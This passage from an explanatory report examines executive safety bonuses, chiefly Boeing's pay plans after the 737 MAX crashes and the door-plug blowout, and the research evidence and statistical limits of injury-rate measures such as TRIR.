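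Covered wire would probably not have prevented the Eaton fire. Utilities install it mainly on local distribution lines, and the county's investigators traced this fire to high-voltage transmission towers.

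## Aviation: Boeing's pay changes after its accidents, and the airlines

Two Boeing 737 MAX passenger jets crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In January 2024, a door plug, which is a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an almost new 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines, but nobody died.

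Boeing's executive bonus had no safety measure before the first crash. The company added safety measures in 2021, gave them far more weight in its commercial airplane division after the blowout, and reduced that weight a year later.

| Bonus year | Financial weight | Other weight | What the other part covered | Company score (% of target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100% | 0% | – | 166% |
| 2022 | 75% | 25% | Product safety, employee safety, quality, climate, diversity | 111% |
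| 2024, commercial airplanes | 40% | 60% | Safety and quality | 0% |
| 2024, defense and services | 75% | 25% | Safety and quality | 0% and 56% |
| 2025 | 80% | 20% | Safety and "execution" | 131% |

### The 2018 bonus

Boeing's 2019 proxy statement describes a bonus that depended on free cash flow (50%), core earnings per share (25%) and revenue (25%). Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after spending on plant and equipment. All three results beat their targets, and the company score was 166%.

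Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, had a target bonus of $2.975 million. The committee multiplied the company score by a personal score of more than 100%, so he received a bonus of over $4.9 million. It justified his personal score by citing record cash flow, revenue and airplane deliveries, and did not mention the crash in Indonesia. It also used its discretion to adjust earnings upward for the cost of two military programs and a lawsuit, and downward for lower taxes than planned.

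Boeing defended such a plan by arguing that financial measures also reward quality, because getting the work right the first time raises revenue and earnings. This is true in the long run, since airlines do not pay for jets they cannot fly. But Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, seven years before the first crash, and the long-term awards covered only three years. One of these awards, which depended on shareholder return, paid the maximum of 400% of its target value for a period that ended 17 days before the second crash.

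The clawback policy covered misconduct that led to a correction of the accounts, as well as fraud and bribery. It had no safety ground.

### The first safety measures

The board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, and the compensation committee had to consult it when judging executives. In 2020, after Muilenburg had left, the board extended the clawback policy to cover product safety. Boeing can now recover pay from an executive who compromises product safety by breaking a rule, or who negligently supervises someone who does, if the breach could seriously harm the company, its customers or the public. The board may publicize a recovery but does not have to, so outsiders might never learn of one.

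The next chief executive, David Calhoun, received a special share award worth $7.0 million in 2020. One of its conditions was the safe return of the 737 MAX to service. Democratic senators objected that this gave him a reason to hurry the regulators. The award never paid out because another condition was that a new jet, the 777X, enter service by the end of 2023, and that program was running late.

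By 2022, operational goals, including safety and quality, carried 25% of the weight in Boeing's executive incentive pay. The company's 2023 proxy statement lists the five goals, each worth five points at target. Boeing met the goals for product safety, climate and diversity, and missed those for employee injuries and quality. The quality goal was to reduce rework, which is work redone because it was faulty. Boeing blamed the miss on inexperienced staff and supply disruptions, which are also reasons to worry about how well a factory is building airplanes.

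The five points lost for quality reduced Calhoun's bonus by about $154,000, to $3,418,800. The bonus was his $2.8 million target multiplied by a company score of 111% and a personal score of 110%. The personal score, which the board gave partly for his leadership on safety, added about $311,000. The committee also used its discretion to count free cash flow as $4.5 billion instead of $2.3 billion when calculating the bonus, because Boeing had been unable to deliver jets to Chinese airlines.

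Safety had no weight in the long-term award, although executives had to complete a safety training course to receive it. Product safety, employee safety and quality together accounted for 2% of Calhoun's target pay.

### What the expert panel found

After the crashes, Congress passed a law that required an independent review of Boeing's safety management. The panel included specialists from NASA, airlines and unions. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews, and it published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. (The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates aviation in the United States.)

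The panel found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Many employees did not know about the company's safety program or doubted that it would last. Few people at any level were familiar with the safety measures, which is also a problem for a bonus plan, because people can't respond to measures they don't know.

The panel addressed executive pay only briefly. It calculated that product safety had contributed about 4% of the 2022 bonus (five of the 116 points in the score it used). It drew no conclusion from the figure, and none of its 53 recommendations concerned executive pay. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53.

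The panel was more concerned about pay below the executive level. The FAA delegates some design approvals and airplane inspections to more than 1,000 Boeing employees. Boeing had reorganized their unit to protect them from pressure, but the panel said managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. An inspector who might lose a raise for rejecting an airplane has a much more direct incentive than an executive with five points of bonus tied to product safety.

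### After the door plug

Fortune (2024) reported that Calhoun asked for no bonus for 2023, giving up $2.8 million. The board agreed, and it also cut senior executives' upcoming long-term awards by 22%, matching the fall in the share price since the accident. Calhoun's award fell from $17 million to $13.25 million. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024) quotes the company's explanation that the cut would hold leaders accountable for the fall in the share price.

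The cut removed a windfall, which is worth doing, but it was hardly a penalty. Companies set these awards in dollars and convert them into shares, so after the share price fell 22%, $17 million would have bought about 28% more shares than before the accident. Cutting the award by 22% left Calhoun with roughly the number of shares he would have received without the accident.

The changes to the 2024 bonus went further. In the commercial division, the operational weight rose from 25% to 60%. Boeing dropped climate and diversity, and measured:

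- rework and "traveled work", which is work done out of sequence, after an airplane has moved on from the station where it belongs
- rework on joints in the 787's fuselage
- deliveries of 737 MAX jets built before 2023
- employee injuries

Traveled work, which is work done out of sequence, was directly relevant to the accident, and AJOT names it as one of the causes. Workers had opened the door plug to repair rivets, then closed it without four bolts that should have held it in place. Deliveries of stored jets are harder to justify as a measure of safety because they also bring in cash.

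Boeing added a safety condition to the performance shares that made up 55% of the long-term award. The company had to survey its safety culture and set limits in its factories beyond which an airplane could not move forward without a risk assessment. Executives would lose a quarter of the payout if the company finished either task in 2025 instead of 2024, and all of it if it finished either one after 2025. The condition depended on when the tasks were finished, not on what the survey found.

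Boeing's commercial division scored zero for 2024. The company's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) reports an average payout of 14% of target for the top executives, and nothing for Calhoun, who left in 2024. His successor, Kelly Ortberg, was not in the plan.

An opinion column in the NZ Herald argued that the board, by changing the pay criteria only in 2024, had in effect admitted its own failure over the previous four years. According to Fortune (2024), some investors opposed Calhoun's $33 million package for 2023 and his re-election to the board, and the proxy adviser Glass Lewis recommended voting against him and two other directors. Shareholders approved the package and re-elected him. At a Senate hearing in June, with relatives of the crash victims in the room, Senator Josh Hawley accused Calhoun of cutting corners on safety to increase profit and his own pay.

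### Back to 80% financial

The 60% weight lasted one year. For 2025 Boeing replaced the separate division scores with a single score for executives and more than 100,000 other employees. Financial results made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on safety and "execution", which included milestones for new airplanes and defense programs. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) shows how the score reached 131%.

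| Measure | Weight | Points earned | Payout on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 | 190% |
| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 | 200% |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Total | 100 | 131 | |

Boeing scored almost the maximum for free cash flow, even though it was minus $0.5 billion after adjustments, because the company had planned for a much worse result. Ortberg received $3.93 million. If Boeing had scored zero for safety and execution, he would still have received 116% of his target.

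It is impossible to tell how much of the 15 points came from safety because, according to Boeing's 2026 *Proxy Statement*, the committee judged the goals as a whole and gave them no individual weights. The company reported good safety results, including a recordable injury rate of 1.54 against a target of 1.6, and the problems it listed were mostly delays in certifying new jets. The safety results may therefore have been better than 75% suggests, but a plan of this kind would also let good progress on a defense contract offset an increase in defects.

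The two filings also differ on how much rework fell. The proxy statement gives a 60% drop across the airplane programs, and the investor update gives a 30% drop for the 737 and 787. The update gives the 60% figure for traveled work since March 2024, so Boeing may have confused rework with traveled work in the proxy statement.

Boeing argues that a single score gets employees in every division to work toward the same priorities. The argument has some merit, since a mistake at one Boeing plant becomes rework at the next. But safety now counts for much less in the division that builds passenger jets. For its head, Stephanie Pope, the 20% weight is equal to 3% of target pay, while a 60% weight would be equal to 9%. For Ortberg, the 20% weight is equal to 2.7% of target pay, similar to the share for Transocean's chief executive in 2010, and part of that is for execution rather than safety.

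A better defense of the 2025 plan is that the FAA had tied production to safety. After the blowout, the FAA capped how many 737s Boeing could build each month. Boeing had to keep six factory measures within agreed limits before the agency would raise the cap, which it did in late 2025. Building more jets brings in more revenue and cash, so the 80% of the plan based on financial results depended partly on those measures. But the FAA created this link, and it will weaken if the agency lifts the cap.

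Boeing is keeping the 80/20 split for 2026. The new long-term awards depend on cash flow, shareholder return and staying with the company, and include no safety measure. An accident can still lower executives' pay by hurting the company's finances, as the awards for 2023 to 2025 show. The performance shares paid nothing because free cash flow over the three years was minus $11.8 billion, against a target of $15.5 billion. Boeing attributed this mainly to the production slowdown after the blowout, a strike and trouble with defense programs.

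A clawback may also cost an executive less than it appears to. When Boeing hired Jesus Malave as finance chief in 2025, it gave him $7 million in cash to make up for shares that his previous employer had clawed back. Nothing suggests that this clawback was related to safety, but a new employer could just as easily reimburse an executive for one that was.

### Measuring safety without accidents

Fatal crashes are too rare to use as an annual measure of safety. No major American airline or regional partner had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, so a bonus for avoiding such crashes would have paid out year after year, whether or not managers were careful.

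The arithmetic is similar for a manufacturer. Suppose flaws in a company's airplanes cause one fatal crash every ten years on average. The chance of a year without one is about 90%. If worse management doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 82%, and a board could not tell the difference from one year's record. Even over ten years, the worse company would have about a 14% chance of no fatal crashes. A fatality gate also wouldn't have affected anyone's pay after the door-plug accident, because no one died.

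The six measures that Boeing agreed with the FAA record what happens in the factory.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of production workers rated proficient |
| Notice-of-escape rework | Hours spent fixing faulty parts that arrived from suppliers or Boeing's own parts plants |
| Supplier shortages | Missing parts |
| Rework hours per airplane | Hours spent redoing work in final assembly |
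| Travelers at factory rollout | Jobs still unfinished when an airplane leaves the factory |
| Ticketing performance | Defects that earlier checks missed, found before delivery |

These numbers are large enough to show a trend within a year, and they closely fit the door-plug accident, which began with faulty rivets from a supplier and a repair done late. They would have done little to prevent the two crashes, which came from a design flaw, because a 737 MAX assembled without defects would have had the same software. None of the six measures covers design, or whether engineers and pilots can get a hazard taken seriously. The factory measures can also improve when the work hasn't, since rework hours fall if inspectors find fewer mistakes, even if workers make just as many.

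### Why fewer incident reports can be a bad sign

Aviation's main source of information about hazards is its own employees. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too early, and perhaps nobody else notices. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the pilot files a report, and a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews it. If the committee accepts the report, neither the FAA nor the airline normally punishes the pilot, though extra training is possible. The protection doesn't cover deliberate recklessness, crimes, or flying drunk. The airline gives up the chance to punish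 one pilot, but it may learn that several crews have misread the same instruction and can change it before it leads to a collision.

A bonus for fewer reports would undermine this exchange. The quickest way to reduce the number is to discourage people from filing, just as a company can lower its injury rate by not recording injuries. The hazards would remain, and managers would know less about them. This could do more harm than underreporting injuries, because an injured worker may need a doctor, whereas the report is often the only record of a near miss.

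Boeing had a reporting problem even without a bonus for low report counts. The FAA's expert panel found that employees doubted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting system, and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently pass the reports on. Some of the managers who investigated reports also decided on raises and promotions. If those managers had earned more when there were fewer reports, employees would have had even more reason to keep quiet. Only Boeing's sites in Washington state had an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and the panel recommended one at every site.

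Paying for more reports also has a drawback, since employees can file trivial ones. It would make more sense to reward what managers do with the reports, such as how quickly they investigate and whether they tell the employee the outcome. The panel found Boeing inconsistent in telling employees the outcome, and the company says it has since improved Speak Up to keep them informed.

The choice of measure matters even more when the bonus covers the whole workforce. Alaska Air Group, the parent of Alaska Airlines, has for years paid most of its employees a bonus that depends partly on safety, alongside profit and costs. If such a plan rewarded fewer incident reports, a mechanic who reported a mistake could lower the pay of thousands of colleagues.

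## Whether safety-linked pay reduces harm: studies across companies

The history of one company can't show what a safety bonus does, because nobody knows how many injuries BP or Boeing would have had under a different pay plan. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing hundreds of companies with and without safety terms in their executives' contracts. There are fewer of these studies than you might expect, given how popular the practice is. *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review by the research institute RAND Europe for Lloyd's Register Foundation, found 80 relevant studies in a decade of academic articles on senior managers and workplace safety. Only a few dealt with pay, and RAND judged their evidence mixed. The only randomized trial among the 80 tested a training program for leaders of small businesses. After a year, the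 businesses had better formal policies, but their employees had noticed no improvement in how leaders handled safety.

### Safety terms and recorded injuries

The study closest to the question is *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, which accounting researchers presented at a conference in January 2022. They found fewer injuries at companies where executives' pay depended on workplace safety, and more injuries where bonuses responded more strongly to performance. The conference abstract doesn't give the size of either association.

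Another result that seems to support safety pay may come from a misreading. According to RAND's review, a study led by Haga, with more than 31,000 observations, found fewer injuries where the chief executive's pay depended on injury figures. But the article, *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021), is about how much power chief executives hold. Its main finding is that employees had fewer injuries and illnesses between 2002 and 2011 when the chief executive had strong formal authority, and its abstract does not mention safety terms in pay.

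Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, studied Australia's 200 largest listed companies from 2009 to 2021. Their regression used 680 yearly company records and controlled for company size, finances, board structure and whether the industry was dangerous. Companies that tied executive pay to ESG goals had about 1.1 fewer lost-time injuries per million hours worked in the following year than companies that did not. For a company with 2,000 full-time employees, that difference is about four injuries a year.

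The study's summary describes the pay as accounting for health and safety performance, but the database recorded only whether pay depended on any ESG or sustainability factor. A bonus counted in the study may therefore have depended on carbon emissions instead, which makes it hard to credit the pay with so large an effect. The model also explained less than 9% of the variation in injury rates, and the companies supplied the injury figures themselves.

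### Companies that choose safety pay

Companies whose boards choose to tie pay to safety aren't typical, partly because their work tends to be more dangerous. A mining company has more reason to adopt a safety measure than a software company does, and it also has more injuries. In Vezér and Wennerström's global sample, even among companies in dangerous industries, those with safety-linked pay had about twice the median injury rate of those without it. If researchers don't fully account for such differences, safety-linked pay will look useless or harmful even when it works.

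Careful management distorts the comparison in the other direction. A board that worries about its workers may add safety to the bonus, hire more safety staff and replace old machines in the same year, and a study may then attribute the effects of the new staff and machines to the bonus. The Australian data show signs of this. Companies with ESG-linked pay scored 4.7 points higher on a 100-point index of safety policies, teams, training and certification. When Bentley and colleagues held that index constant, the difference in injury rates shrank only slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.1 per million hours. But the index mostly records whether a company has these things, not how good they are, so better management could still explain much of the remaining difference.

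Timing can also make a bonus look effective, because boards often add a safety measure after a bad year. Suppose a company that averages 20 serious injuries a year has 30 in one year and responds with a new bonus plan. The next year's total will probably be closer to 20 even if the plan has no effect. If it is 20, a simple before-and-after comparison will show that injuries fell by a third.

The conference study is open to all these problems, and they don't cancel out in any predictable way. Differences in how dangerous the work is would make the effect of safety-linked pay look smaller than it is, while good management and the timing of adoption after bad years would make it look larger. The study also relies on injury counts, which a safety bonus can lower by discouraging people from recording injuries.

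### Opposite findings from one board reform

A rule change can help researchers if it forces some companies to change and leaves others alone, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2003, after a series of accounting scandals, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that most of a listed company's directors, and everyone on its compensation committee, be independent of management. Companies that already met these rules had little to change, so researchers can use them as a comparison group.

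The 2022 conference study found that injuries rose at companies whose boards became independent under the reforms of that period, and that these companies became less likely to tie executive pay to workplace safety. The researchers had thought that outside directors might either stop managers from cutting safety spending for short-term gains or push for higher short-term earnings themselves.

Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang found the reverse in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), using data from 1996 to 2008. At companies that had to make their boards independent, the injury rate fell by 9% of the sample average relative to the comparison group, and the chance of a workplace violating federal safety standards fell by 17%. These companies spent more on safety and became more likely to link the chief executive's pay to it. The improvement was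 concentrated at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investors owned more of the shares.

The studies disagree about what independent directors did, but injuries rose where boards became less likely to use safety pay and fell where they became more likely to use it. This is some support for safety pay, but well short of proof, because new directors change many things at once. Guo and Wang's companies also raised their safety spending, and the results don't show how much of the 9% came from the spending and how much from the pay terms.

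A change in how injuries were recorded may explain part of the disagreement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates most private workplaces, changed its recording rules in 2002, just before the board reform. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) uses data starting in 2002 because the figures before and after the change aren't comparable. Guo and Wang's data span the change, and their comparison group corrects for it only if the new rules affected both groups of companies equally.

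Bradley and colleagues studied how injury rates vary with the number of stock analysts following a company, using 31,336 yearly workplace records from 1,856 companies, ending in 2011. Injury rates were 16% lower at the upper quartile of analyst coverage than at the lower. When brokerage firms closed or merged, some companies lost coverage for reasons unrelated to safety, and injury rates at their workplaces were then 33% higher than at similar ones. That seems too large an effect for the loss of some coverage. Companies with more analysts were also more likely to have safety terms in the chief executive's contract, but here too the pay terms accompanied other safety measures. The same companies invested more in safety and had higher ratings for safety culture.

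### The pressure that safety pay has to offset

Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel combined OSHA's injury records with companies' financial data to study whether workers get hurt when companies try hard to meet analysts' earnings forecasts. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017) reports that companies that met or only just beat the forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies, including those that missed.

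Caskey and Ozel found two likely causes. Companies that barely reached the forecast seem to have cut spending that managers can postpone, such as safety training and supervision, and to have asked employees for more work in the same time. The result is still a correlation, and a company that barely reaches its forecast may be short of money for other reasons, which alone could lead to worn equipment and tired staff.

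The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, at companies with large government contracts (which they can lose over a poor safety record), and in states where an injury costs the employer more in workers' compensation. In each case managers had another reason to avoid injuries, which makes the explanation more convincing. A safety bonus is meant to give managers such a reason, though Caskey and Ozel report no test of one. The bonus would have to be large enough to compete with the rewards for earnings, and it often isn't. At PG&E in 2025, beating the earnings target by two cents a share added twice as much to the chief executive's bonus as two deaths took away.

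Share options can increase the pressure. An option gains value if the share price rises but can't fall below zero, so its owner profits from big price swings. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) found more workplace violations, and more serious ones, at companies whose chief executives had more to gain from such swings. The conference study found the same pattern for injuries. For stronger evidence of causation, Chircop and colleagues used a 2005 accounting rule that made companies count stock-based pay as an expense. Companies gave executives fewer options after the rule took effect.

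However, *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* used the same rule and found that ordinary employees' options seem to reduce injuries by keeping staff longer and encouraging them to cooperate. Both findings can be true, but together they make the rule harder to use as an experiment. If the rule reduced both kinds of options, it made workplaces safer in one way and more dangerous in another, so each study has to separate the effect it is measuring from the opposite one.

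Pensions and other deferred pay seem to have the opposite effect from executives' stock options. A study by Wu and colleagues, described in RAND's review, used more than 30,000 observations and found fewer injuries where chief executives were owed more deferred pay. An executive waiting for a pension has a reason to avoid anything that could ruin the company. But cautious people may also prefer jobs with good pensions, so the result may partly reflect executives' temperament.

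Most of this American research leaves out the industries where safety pay is most common. The OSHA survey it relies on did not cover employers whose safety other federal agencies regulate, such as mines. Bradley and colleagues also excluded electric and gas utilities, following Caskey and Ozel. The results therefore describe mainly factories, warehouses and similar workplaces. All of these studies measure ordinary injuries rather than explosions, dam failures or wildfires, which are too rare for this kind of comparison.

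### Pay tied to social and environmental goals in general

There is more research on ESG-linked pay as a whole. In 2019 Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor reported that large American companies cut their emissions, produced more green innovations and became more valuable after tying executive pay to social and environmental goals. They argued that such goals draw managers' attention to people, such as employees and neighbors, who matter to profit mainly in the long run. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues also found that companies in many countries had better ESG results, but not better financial results, after adopting ESG-linked pay. Both studies face the selection problem, because a company that has decided to cut emissions may change its bonus plan as part of the same decision. A fall in emissions is also only indirect evidence about injuries.

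*Beyond ESG* (Gantchev, 2026) finds that companies tend to add performance measures, ESG or not, after many shareholders have voted against executives' pay, and that they often pick measures that proxy advisers like. To test the measures' effects, the study used the peer groups that the proxy adviser ISS draws up to compare companies' pay. A company that only just qualifies as a peer is much like one that only just fails to, so the difference in their influence is close to random. The added measures raised shareholders' approval of executive pay and reduced the number of shareholder proposals.

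A board that adopts a safety measure to win a vote has no particular reason to set a difficult target or change how the company works. Studies that mix such boards with ones that care about safety will find a smaller average effect than the serious plans produce. Gantchev's result is about why companies add measures and how shareholders respond, so it doesn't rule out that some of the measures also reduce harm.

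Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that S&P 500 companies missed their ESG targets far less often than their financial ones. This fits WTW's finding that ESG measures pay out well above target on average. Easy targets are a more likely explanation than effective incentives. Financial measures usually carry much more money, so if the incentives explained the results, companies should have met their financial targets at least as often.

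### What managers say about their bonuses

After the BP disasters, investigators recommended that companies include process safety in their incentive schemes. In *Do incentives work?* (2014), Sarah Maslen and Andrew Hopkins examined how far companies in hazardous industries had done this and whether it made sense. They read company documents and interviewed managers, since injury statistics don't show what managers think. Their question came from an old disagreement between economists, who tend to assume that people respond predictably to money, and sociologists, who point to many other motives.

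The interviews supported neither side completely. *Safety Rewards* (Oswald, Sherratt and Smith, 2019) reports that money alone does not motivate people to be safe. A financial incentive works by appealing to other motives, such as the need for approval. A manager learns from a scorecard what senior people will ask about, and wants to have a good answer.

If executives respond mainly to approval rather than money, that would explain how a safety measure worth 3% of their pay could have any influence. It would also weaken the case for the bonus, because a chief executive who asks every week about overdue tests of relief valves might achieve as much without one. The counterargument is that a bonus formula commits the company in writing and continues to apply when senior people are busy with something else.

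Managers may not know how much money influences them, and few would like to admit in interviews that they looked after safety for the bonus. The interview samples are also small compared with those in the statistical studies. *Safety management through values* (2019), which covered performance agreements and incentives in oil and gas, mining and chemicals, drew on interviews with 41 senior managers. These interviews also can't show whether accidents became less frequent.

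*Risky Rewards*, a book by Hopkins and Maslen, examines how company bonuses affect safety, including the harm badly designed ones can do. Oswald and colleagues' case study concerned rewards for frontline workers, not executives. They concluded that rewards can influence the behavior of more than half of these workers, but only help if people consider the reward decisions fair. By that standard, an executive who keeps a safety bonus after a death on site may make the scheme less effective for everyone below them.

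### What a death costs a chief executive

PIRC, a British firm that advises investors on how to vote at annual meetings, examined what happens to bonuses after deaths at work. The Guardian reported that in 2019 employees died at 22 of the companies PIRC examined, and that 12 of the 22 did not cut the top executive's bonus. Two of those 12 had policies that explicitly linked executive pay to safety.

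PIRC also estimated that a death reduced the top executive's bonus by an average of £33,628, according to *What's the price of a life?* (Moore, 2021). The estimate covered FTSE 350 companies with at least one death in four years of reports. It was based on the size of the bonus, how much of it depended on health and safety, and how far the company reduced it in years with deaths. Average pay for a FTSE 100 chief executive was then just under £4 million a year, so the loss was less than 1% of that. At the construction company Balfour Beatty, the loss was £12,500.

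The analysis found no evidence that linking pay to safety had reduced deaths. But it looked only at companies where someone had died, so it left out any company whose pay plan helped it avoid deaths altogether. PIRC's figures are better evidence of how weak the penalty usually was. There is little reason to expect an effect from a safety measure that barely changes pay after a death, and a study that finds none has not tested whether a larger penalty would work.

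Shareholders don't reliably push for larger bonus cuts after workplace deaths. In the Australian cases that Guerdon Associates collected, between 2% and 33% of votes went against the company's pay report after a year with a workplace death, and there was no clear link between the size of that vote and whether the board had cut the bonus.

### Paying executives to keep workers alive

Many people find the practice distasteful because keeping workers alive is a legal and moral duty, and nobody should need a bonus to do it. Paying extra for it suggests that the duty is optional, like a sales target. A formula that deducts a set amount for each death also seems to put a price on a life. Guerdon Associates note that this is one reason some boards prefer to judge each death separately.

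The usual reply is that executives already earn more when costs fall, through the bonus formula or the share price, and safety usually costs money. Moore argues that if a death costs a chief executive less than 1% of pay and a successful cost-cutting program adds 20% or more, some will choose the cuts. Taking safety out of the bonus on moral grounds would leave that incentive in place. A company that took the objection seriously would also have to stop rewarding cost cuts, or pay executives only a salary, and few boards are willing to do either.

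The reply is persuasive about deductions but less so about rewards. Canceling a bonus after a preventable death treats safety as a condition of being paid for anything else, which is close to the objectors' own view. Paying Transocean's executives 115% of their safety target in the year of the blowout, as the formula would have done, is much harder to defend on these grounds.

The reply also depends on the size of the deduction. A small one may be worse than none, because an executive may see it as a fee that settles the matter. In response to PIRC's figures, Kevin Rowan, head of health and safety at Britain's Trades Union Congress, asked why any manager or worker should take safety seriously if the boardroom doesn't consider it important. A £12,500 cut in a chief executive's pay could give managers and workers the impression that the boardroom doesn't consider safety important.

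## Injury counts: chance, underreporting and manipulation

A company's recorded injury rate can fall while the work stays just as dangerous. The company may have had a lucky year, workers may not have reported their injuries, or managers may have found ways to leave injuries out of the count. In each case, an executive whose bonus depends on the rate earns more.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

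Take a company whose employees work 40.4 million hours in a year, with a TRIR of 0.74. (These are Transocean's figures for 2010.) That is about 150 recordable cases. If the work is just as dangerous the next year, the count will probably still differ, in the same way that 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. When many people each run a small, independent risk, the standard deviation of the count, which measures its typical variation, is the square root of the expected number:

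√150 ≈ 12 cases, or 8% of 150

About 95% of the time, the count will be within two standard deviations of the expected number, roughly 126 to 174 cases. So a company whose risk never changes can report a TRIR anywhere from 0.62 to 0.86.

Transocean's bonus scale reacted strongly to changes well inside that range. It paid 150% for a rate 10% better than the target and 75% for a rate 10% worse. According to Transocean, the target of 0.73 was a 5% improvement on the previous year, which is less than the typical variation from luck. If the risk on the company's rigs had been exactly at the target level, luck alone would have put the payout between 80% and 141% in two years out of three. Because the scale added more for a better rate than it deducted for an equally worse one, the payout would have averaged about 108% over many years.

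Executives can also earn the bonus when the work has become more dangerous. If the risk had been 10% above the target level, the executives would still have had about a one-in-eight chance of meeting the target. Comparing two years is harder still, because luck affects both counts. With about 150 cases a year, the count has to change by almost a quarter before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

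Luck matters more at smaller companies. If a company expects only 10 cases a year, the standard deviation is about three cases, or 32% of the expected number. Suppose its chief executive gets the maximum safety payment of $600,000 for eight cases or fewer, and nothing for 13 or more. With no change in safety, the chief executive would get the maximum about one year in three and nothing about one year in five.

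These calculations assume that injuries happen independently. A single accident that hurts several people breaks the assumption and makes the real variation larger.

### A test on construction companies

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues examined monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. They fitted statistical models to each company's past injury rates and checked how well the models predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they concluded that TRIR is 96% to 98% random. Past rates were reasonably useful for prediction only with at least 100 months of data. Changes in TRIR had no discernible association with deaths.

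They also calculated how precisely a measured rate reveals the underlying one. The table gives some of their 95% ranges.

| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | Range if the measured TRIR is 0.5 | Range if it is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 0.11–1.46 | 0.43–2.34 |
| 5 million | 2,500 | 0.27–0.84 | 0.68–1.48 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 0.34–0.74 | 0.76–1.32 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 0.38–0.66 | 0.82–1.22 |
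| 50 million | 25,000 | 0.42–0.60 | 0.88–1.13 |

A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to justify reporting a TRIR of 1.0 to one decimal place. Two decimal places, which boards routinely use in bonus targets, would take about 30 billion hours. Hallowell and colleagues concluded that companies that judge performance by TRIR are probably rewarding luck, and that TRIR should not be the main safety measure in incentive pay. They acknowledged that they had often used it to judge which safety practices work.

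The study reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours worked over 15 years, which can't be right, because the ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers. A total of 3.26 billion would be plausible, at about 11,000 workers per company. The ranges in the table don't depend on this figure, because they follow from the arithmetic of rare events.

The "96% to 98% random" result describes how badly a model predicted rates from one period to the next, and a single company may have only a few injuries in a month. TRIR can still be informative at a larger scale. If the rate doubled at a company as large as Transocean, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. A weak link between TRIR and deaths could also exist, because deaths are so rare that ten companies' records could easily fail to show it. Still, the lack of an observed link fits Transocean's record, in which deaths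 rose while TRIR improved.

Luck is a smaller problem for research that covers thousands of workplaces, because good and bad years largely cancel out. Underreporting remains a problem even at that scale, because it nearly always lowers the count.

### From the worker to the log

An injury has to pass through several people's hands before it affects an executive's bonus:

1. The worker has to connect the injury with the job and tell someone. A sore back that develops over months may never seem like an injury at all.
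2. The supervisor has to pass the report on.
3. A first-aider or clinic treats the worker, and the treatment helps to determine whether the case is recordable.
4. The person who keeps the company's injury log decides whether the injury came from work and whether the treatment went beyond first aid.
5. The site sends its total to head office, which calculates the company's rate.

Many injuries are never counted because workers don't report them. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The highest figure concerns compensation claims for back pain among nursing home workers, not reports to the employer. In the studies that asked about reports to management, the share of workers who had not reported ranged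 from 20% among carpenters' apprentices to 74% among cleaners with symptoms from chemicals. Some of those symptoms, such as a cough, might not have qualified for the injury log. Nearly all the studies were one-time surveys that relied on workers' memories.

Workers gave similar reasons across the studies for not reporting injuries. They feared the consequences, didn't know how to report, found it too much trouble, or thought the injury was minor or just part of the job. In a 2009 government survey cited by OSHA (2016), two-thirds of occupational health practitioners had observed workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury.

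Investigators find injuries that drop out later by comparing company logs with other records. OSHA began a series of such audits in 2009, with inspectors checking logs against medical records and interviewing workers and managers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported the results up to October 2011 in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). Almost half of the 264 worksites had errors that would have changed the injury rate OSHA used to choose workplaces for inspection. But the most common mistakes were fairly minor, such as recording the wrong number of days off work, which would not affect TRIR. The worksites were not a representative sample, so the audits can't show how common such errors are nationally.

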